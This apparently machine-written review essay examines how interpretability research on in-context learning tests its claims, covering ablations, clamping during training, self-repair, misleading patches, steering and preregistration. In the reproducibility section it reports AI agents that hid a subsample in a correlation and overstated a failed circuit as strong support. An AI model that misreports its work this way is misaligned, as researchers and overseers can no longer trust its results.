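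Xu's smallest model provides a much better test. It has 51 million weights and had learned to repeat a code word from earlier in a text, which it did correctly 84% of the time. Removing four heads lowered accuracy to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer gave 85%. Both removals raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, from 1.71 to about 1.8. Removing all 16 heads in the layer raised it to 3.96, so the loss could reflect general damage. Removing only the most important of the four heads lowered accuracy to 60%, so the size of the group also mattered.

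In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) removed increasing numbers of attention heads, from 1 to 300, from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one of them, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this probability was 4.3% with one induction head removed, 2.4% with 20, 3.3% with 40 and 1.4% with 100, an uneven decline. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, it stayed near 0.06% because the model hardly showed the behaviour to begin with.

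In seven of Bajaj and colleagues' eight models, removing random heads *raised* the probability. They suggest that some other heads may normally work against copying. Comparing induction-head removal only with random removal would overstate the damage in these models, so a team should also report the intact model's result.

### Intervening while the model learns

Olsson and colleagues changed a model's design before training by adding smeared keys. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) controlled parts of the computation during training to find out why induction heads appear suddenly. They used two-layer models without MLP blocks. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, while the model guessed between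 the two labels, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

A sudden rise like this can occur when several parts are useful only in combination. Suppose a model's output is a × b × c, and all three have to reach 1. If all three start at 0.1, a change in a affects the output only a hundredth as much as it would if b and c were 1, so training barely improves a at first. The same is true of b and c, so the output hardly changes until all three have grown. If b and c start at 1 instead, a improves smoothly from the beginning.

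To look for such parts in the real model, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of its computations. They fixed these at the correct result from the start and let the rest of the model learn as usual. They did this in a version with only one active induction head:

| Held at the correct result | How the rest learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A long plateau, then a rise over about 200,000 training steps |
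| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything in the first layer | A plateau, then a rise over about 75,000 steps |
| Everything needed to find the matching character | Smoothly |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a rise over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and the copying | More smoothly |

They concluded that the first layer, the matching of characters, and the copying of the label develop together. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on matching and assumed that copying was easy.

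These experiments show what affects learning, which snapshots of an undisturbed training run can't show. But the team fitted the division into three parts to the results instead of predicting it. They chose the clamps step by step as they saw the results, and they explain in a footnote that they gave the toy model three quantities because they had found three parts in the real one.

The team then varied the training data. Adding more kinds of character slowed only the matching, and adding more labels slowed only the copying. This result could have turned out differently, so it is better evidence for the division. The team say the pattern makes intuitive sense but don't report having expected it.

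Singh and colleagues hoped their three parts would help explain why in-context learning fades during long training. This now looks less likely as a general explanation, because Wurgaft and colleagues found fading in models without induction heads.

A forecast of a clamp's effect should name a computation rather than a particular head. When Xu trained the 51-million-weight model from six seeds, the method picked out a different set of heads for the code-word task each time. A team could instead predict, for example, that clamping the first layer will at least halve the length of the rise in ten new training runs.

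### When other components compensate

Removing a component can make it look unimportant because others take over. In Singh and colleagues' trained model, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. But when they kept that head and switched off every other head in its layer, the model still reached 98% accuracy.

Language models can also compensate for a removed component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures such compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, over a million tokens of text. If a head adds 2 to the model's score for the right token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. The measurements showed partial compensation for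 many heads in the later layers.

A small drop in performance after an ablation doesn't refute an account by itself, because other components may compensate for the one removed. But if defenders can blame every small drop on compensation, no ablation can count against the account. They can avoid this by predicting which components will compensate and how far performance will fall if researchers remove those too. They can also predict how well a head will do when the other heads in its layer are switched off, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

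### What to put in place of a head's output

The size of an ablation's effect depends on what replaces the missing output. Saldaña Ulloa and Xu used zero, while Yin and Steinhardt used the head's average output. Suppose one component of a head's output varies between 4 and 6 depending on the prompt, with an average of 5. Replacing it with 5 removes only the variation, which carries information about the prompt. Replacing it with zero also removes the constant 5, which later layers may need to work normally. If zero ablation lowers accuracy by 20 points and mean ablation lowers it by 2, most of the 20-point drop probably came from removing the constant.

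Mean ablation can instead understate a head's importance. If a team replaces a function-vector head's output on antonym prompts with its average over antonym prompts, the average still carries the task information, so the head will look unimportant. Averaging over many different tasks makes this error much less likely.

Researchers can also replace the head's output with its output on another prompt, as in the Pythia-1B study of compensation. This keeps the values realistic but can add misleading information, as when an output from a translation prompt might push the model towards translating. A team can run two of these methods with little extra work, but should decide beforehand which one will determine whether the prediction passed.

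### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. If a is the activation in the source run, b the activation in the run they want to change, and v a direction of length 1, then:

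patched activation = b + ((a − b) · v) v

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both prompts. Let the activations for the two prompts be a = (2, 0) and b = (−2, 0). Patching all of a into b gives (2, 0), and the output stays the same. But if v points halfway between the two positive axes, patching only the component along v gives (0, 2). The output then changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero.

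Makelov and colleagues found this effect in factual recall and in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It may explain why researchers have been able to edit a fact by changing weights that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether, since they present a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests and argue that patching there is less prone to the problem.

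One remedy is to patch the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, patching the direction perpendicular to v gives (0, −2), which cancels the effect of the first patch.

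This often happens when researchers train a direction to have as large an effect as possible. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction changed the answer three times as much as patching the whole final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. Their results support Wu and colleagues' point that training matters, but they also support the original warning. Much of the measured effect did not come from the network's normal computation, so a direction with a larger effect is not necessarily a better explanation.

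### Steering without finding the natural mechanism

Steering gives researchers even more freedom, because they choose both the direction and the strength. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with causal claims about such directions. One direction can change several behaviours, it can work on some inputs and fail on similar ones, and several directions can produce the same change. The paper cites a refusal direction, found in chat-formatted text, that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

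Function vectors raise the same concern. Shan cites evidence that they can change a model's behaviour even though they differ across input formats. If a model represents the antonym task differently in a list and in a question, a vector that works on both may not be the representation it normally uses for either. The model might also do the task differently when the prompt contains examples.

A function vector can steer a model even if the model doesn't use that vector to learn tasks from examples. This may not matter to people who use steering to control a model, as long as it works reliably. Those who use it to explain in-context learning can point out that disabling function-vector heads also lowers few-shot accuracy. A more direct test would use prompts with antonym examples. A team could predict that removing the antonym direction from the model's activations will lower accuracy by at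 least 20 points, and that removing random directions will cause no comparable drop. It could also predict that replacing the antonym vector with a translation vector will make the model translate the query, even though all the examples are antonyms. If the model kept giving antonyms after both changes, the vector would still be a way to steer it, but probably not how it learns the task from examples.

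## How often the standards are met

It is unclear how many studies of in-context learning test predictions the researchers recorded in advance. The closest published counts cover interpretability in general and measure something slightly different.

### What researchers have counted

In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026) published an audit of ten papers in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They wanted to know whether papers that make causal claims about a model's parts also state the assumptions behind those claims. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. One coder rated each paper, with these results on three of the four questions:

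| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have a section on its assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it include a falsifiability test? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it distinguish a measured effect from the assumptions needed to interpret it? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the second row, "partly" means that the paper has a sensitivity analysis but no test that could refute its claim. Two of the three papers marked "partly", including Makelov and colleagues' paper on misleading patches, mainly criticise existing methods.

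Lin and Liu warn against reading these figures as estimates of how common the practices are. They chose the papers deliberately, to cover four areas of research and several major venues. Even in a random sample, zero out of ten would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. Lin and Liu also didn't count preregistration. A team could get a "no" in the second row despite registering every prediction, or a "yes" for a test it thought of after seeing its results.

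They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, who worked only from each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Neither coder found a section on assumptions in any of the 30, but an abstract rarely reveals which sections a paper has. The number of papers that used a measured effect as sufficient support for a causal claim was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. For falsifiability, they report how often the coders agreed but not how many papers passed. The coders gave the same rating to 77% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by chance:

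κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.52, meaning the coders got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A reader who wants to know whether a claim could have failed will usually need the full text.

Other assessments are even less specific. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) cites a 2023 review in which Nauta and colleagues found that one in three explainability papers relied only on anecdotal evidence. Lee and colleagues rated four families of interpretability methods, rather than individual papers, on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and judged that none met all three. None of these assessments separates out research on in-context learning, and no other count of it has turned up.

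### Whether the results can be reproduced

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ran the code of 30 interpretability projects. Human researchers wrote ten of these, including Todd and colleagues' project on function vectors. AI agents produced the other 20. Ten of those tried to replicate known results, including induction heads, and ten addressed open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. An evaluation agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, then went through a checklist for each project.

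| | Human-written | Agent replications | Agent answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate on the checklist | 78.9% | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Projects that adequately reported uncertainty or significance | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Average time for a person to evaluate one project | 3.35 hours | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours |

With ten projects in each group, the overall pass rates are too close to show that people did better than agents. The checklist for agents also had extra items on following instructions. Six of the ten human-written projects reported uncertainty and none of the 20 agent-generated ones did, which is a much clearer difference.

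More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this doesn't mean that 90% of the results failed to reproduce. There are up to 11 checks, including one for needless repetition in the code. A project with an independent 80% chance of passing each of 11 checks would fail at least one 91% of the time. Bai and colleagues also ran the evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

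Some of the failures were more serious. One human-written repository lacked the code for some experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open. In one replication, an agent calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. The correlation on the full data was 0.72. Another agent concluded that its result "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although the circuit it had found achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance.

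Reproducibility is also a different standard from advance prediction. If a team tries 120 combinations of settings and publishes the best one, anyone who runs its code will get the same number, but the settings were still chosen to fit the results. The checklist item on whether a finding holds for a new model comes closer to testing a prediction. But one success is enough to pass, and the evaluation agent may try up to three alternative models or datasets. If a finding held in half of all models, three independent tries would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time.

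### Why advance predictions may be rare

Experiments on language models are often quick. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), two pilot experiments were run and judged within about 15 minutes. When each variant takes minutes, a team may try dozens and see many of the results before deciding exactly what it is testing.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much this freedom can matter in behavioural experiments, which treat language models as participants. It reports results from 2,430 versions of an experiment that tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

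In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a small study of how researchers handle such choices. She and her colleagues asked six PhD students in machine learning to use a registration form while working on a prediction problem. Afterwards, they asked what else the students might have tried if their test results had been disappointing. Although preregistration had just been explained to them, three students described steps that could have made the results unreliable if not fully reported, such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data.

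Quick experiments therefore make it easier to confuse exploring with testing. But they don't explain why a team would skip a registered test at the end, because that test would be quick too. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who find it hard to see the benefit of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She replies that cost used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, so cheap experiments need registration more. Her reply is convincing for a result that nobody else has checked. Registration matters less if other researchers rerun the experiment on new prompts, but a low cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

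A second possible reason is that a team can't prove it hadn't already run its experiment on a public model, and other researchers may have published similar results. This makes registration less convincing, but some recent studies have found ways to reduce the problem:

- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports freezing its plans for three model families before downloading any new weights, and cites file creation times as evidence of the order. Those models had been public for years, so the researchers could still have known about other people's results.
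- *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) states that the registration came before measurements of five new model versions, but after the values for another version were available. Readers can therefore discount the predictions for the version already measured.
- Li and Sreedhar trained models from three additional random seeds and set them aside for later registered predictions without evaluating them. This is the best protection of the three, but it works only for teams that train their own models.

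Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that researchers have little incentive to check existing work because they are under pressure to publish new papers. This is plausible, although they don't measure it. This pressure explains a shortage of replications better than a shortage of registrations, since a registered prediction can be about something new. Researchers who register a prediction risk having it fail, which would make their paper harder to publish.

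*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how chat models respond to misleading persuasion, initially registered two hypotheses, and neither was confirmed. The first was that the models would express more confidence under persuasion, but they expressed less. The second was that an internal signal would predict correct answers better than stated confidence did, but the advantage was only 0.06, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Apart from two later registered studies, the paper labels all its other results exploratory. A team that expects reviewers to penalise failed predictions and exploratory results has a reason not to register. But preregistration became common in psychology despite similar incentives, so a preference for novelty can't be the whole explanation.

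The remaining explanation is that few people in the field expect registration. Suitable registries already exist, and Vaccaro notes that OSF Registries, a general-purpose service, has over 100,000 public registrations and that clinical trials have long required registration. In psychology, the practice spread as simple online forms became available and more journals encouraged it. Machine-learning researchers have adopted other safeguards, such as held-out test data and reproducibility checklists. These examples suggest that they would register more predictions if conferences asked them to, though the comparison between fields is rough.

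### Exploring first and confirming later

Even Lan and colleagues, who want shared standards, think it is good for a new field to start out flexible. Researchers may not yet know how to run the right test. For example, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of ablating each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The correct method removes a head's output before the model combines it with the outputs of other heads, while the "naive" method makes the change afterward. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated across heads (r = 0.057). A team that had registered the naive method could have followed its plan and still learned very little about individual heads.

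Some work is also hard to preregister. One student in Hullman's study realised that their own earlier research on transformer behaviour was hard to preregister because it had been exploratory.

Exploratory findings can still lead to a registered test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) describes a rule for this in a study of how small code-writing models respond to feedback on their mistakes. The registered tests in an earlier experiment had mixed results, while two unplanned comparisons gave p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0020, or 0.025 and 0.020 when multiplied by ten to allow for every possible comparison. The study still treats these results only as new hypotheses and allows only one new registered experiment for each. Without this limit, a false hypothesis could eventually pass by luck if the researchers kept testing it.

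A registered test usually takes little compute when it involves ablation or steering in an open model. When it requires training new models, as in research on why in-context learning fades, a team can reasonably publish exploratory results first and leave the registered test to a later study. The need to explore is a weaker reason to delay registered tests of accounts that have been around for years. For example, Olsson and colleagues published their hypothesis about induction heads in 2022, and it is specific enough for others to register tests of it.

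### The preregistered studies of 2026

Several preprints from 2026 show that researchers can register predictions about language models and report the ones that fail. Of the 14 predictions in Zhu's original study, seven held, four failed and three had split results. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations* has a table of registered items that the study changed, qualified or left out. It also reports some quantities without a verdict because the registration gave neither a test nor a minimum value for them. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that its code passed four of six preliminary checks. One check failed because a fit explained 99.78% of the variance and the plan required 99.9%.

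The records behind such studies are weaker than the word "preregistered" suggests. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that its time-stamped and hashed files are "local records, not a third-party registry". It also identifies which later predictions were made after the experiments. Agarwal and colleagues relied on version control, and Nadaf cites no record that would date his predictions.

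The compression study also used version control. It had a program designed to block publication of any result that hadn't been registered earlier, but nobody had connected it. The study concludes that its timestamp is "a record, not a gate", and that a researcher can't change a prediction afterwards without leaving evidence. The second claim is too strong for a private repository, because the owner can rewrite its history.

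Even a public registry can't show that a registration came before the data unless readers also know when data collection began. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, was registered on the Open Science Framework, so an outside organisation supplied the date. According to the paper, that date is earlier than the preprint's. But researchers usually finish collecting data well before they post a preprint, so the registration could still have come after data collection began.

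These studies are good evidence that preregistration is feasible, but not that it is common, because the list leaves out studies that didn't register predictions. They are preprints, so they may not have had peer reviewers to compare the results with the plans. Only Nadaf's is mainly about in-context learning.

### Proposals and their likely costs

The least demanding proposals ask only for disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to state what results would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also state whether the developers registered these interpretations publicly or with a credible third party. Lin and Liu propose that papers list the assumptions behind each causal claim and, for each assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would count against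 it. This would take little work beyond the tests themselves, but they acknowledge that authors could fill such a section with boilerplate.

Researchers using Vaccaro's more detailed registration form would record the exact model version, settings, full prompts, main outcome and rules for excluding responses. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried, and confirm that they had not started collecting data. If they planned to test several models, they would have to name them all and report every result. She also suggests that conferences ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why not. Registration takes more planning, and researchers sometimes have to report an analysis that later looks like a poor choice. Her form is for behavioural experiments, so interpretability researchers would have to add details such as the layer and the rule for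 choosing heads.

She also argues, against a common view, that sharing code isn't enough. Shared code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't reveal the versions the team tried and dropped. Her form can't force a dishonest team to reveal those versions either, but a false statement on record would be riskier for the team than silence.

Hullman and her colleagues propose a two-stage form that would suit steering experiments well. Researchers first record the problem, data, metrics and baselines, then develop their method and record it before opening the test data. A team could use the first stage to fix its prompts and scoring, and the second to record its chosen layer and strength. This would add little work, but she points out that "it's still an honor system".

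Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't justify a full paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines and keep revising them. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network computes certain mathematical operations. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results hard to compare. Shared guidelines might have exposed the difference earlier.

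This proposal would probably take the most work. The platform needs rules for settling disputes and active users, whom Lan and colleagues say they have not yet recruited. Evaluating projects also takes time. Bai and colleagues report an average of 3.35 hours per human-written project, so evaluating 1,000 projects once would take 3,350 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Their automated evaluator took about an hour per project, but people would still need to check its judgements. Asking authors where and when they recorded their predictions would take far less work and would be a sensible first step.

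### A survey that would measure the rate

A proper survey would start from a list of all preprints, conference papers and journal papers that propose or test a mechanism for in-context learning in language models, for example those from January 2022 to December 2026. The survey team would fix its search terms and inclusion rules in advance. It should not search for words such as "preregistered", because that would favour papers that followed the practice. It would then draw 200 papers at random from the list, with a set number from each year.

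Two coders would read each paper, its appendices, its earlier versions and its code repository. They would independently label every claimed prediction as a fitted result, held-out test, undated prediction or dated prediction, using more than one label if needed. They would also note whether the paper gave a pass criterion, used a new model family or included a matched control. The main result would be the share of papers with at least one dated prediction, so that a single paper with 80 predictions couldn't dominate the count. They would report purely exploratory papers separately, since those papers don't claim to have tested a prediction.

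The coders would then check the date of each record against the earliest sign of the data, such as a results file, an earlier preprint or the release of the model:

| Evidence for the date | How to count it |
|---|---|
| An outside organisation dated the plan before the model's release | Dated prediction |
| An outside organisation dated the plan, and other evidence shows that the data came later | Dated prediction |
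| An outside organisation dated the plan, but the start of data collection is unknown | Unverified |
| The team has only its own timestamps or hashes | Unverified, self-kept record |
| The paper says "preregistered" but gives no record | Undated prediction |

Dated predictions may be rare, so two coders could agree on most papers but disagree about which ones contain a prediction. Suppose each coder finds a dated prediction in 10 of 200 papers, but they have only five of those papers in common. They would agree on 95% of the 200 papers, because both answered "no" for 185. Kappa would be 0.47, and they would agree on only a third of the 15 papers that either one had marked. The team should publish all three figures and have a third person settle the disagreements.

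If the count were ten papers out of 200, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9%. If it were zero, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. If two coders each spent two hours on every paper, the reading would take 800 hours in total. *Frontier Lag* is a useful model for the survey's own plan, because its registration covers the inclusion rules, the coding scale and a check by two human coders. The team could also search public registries for plans to study in-context learning that never led to a paper, since a survey of papers alone would miss registered predictions that failed and went unpublished.
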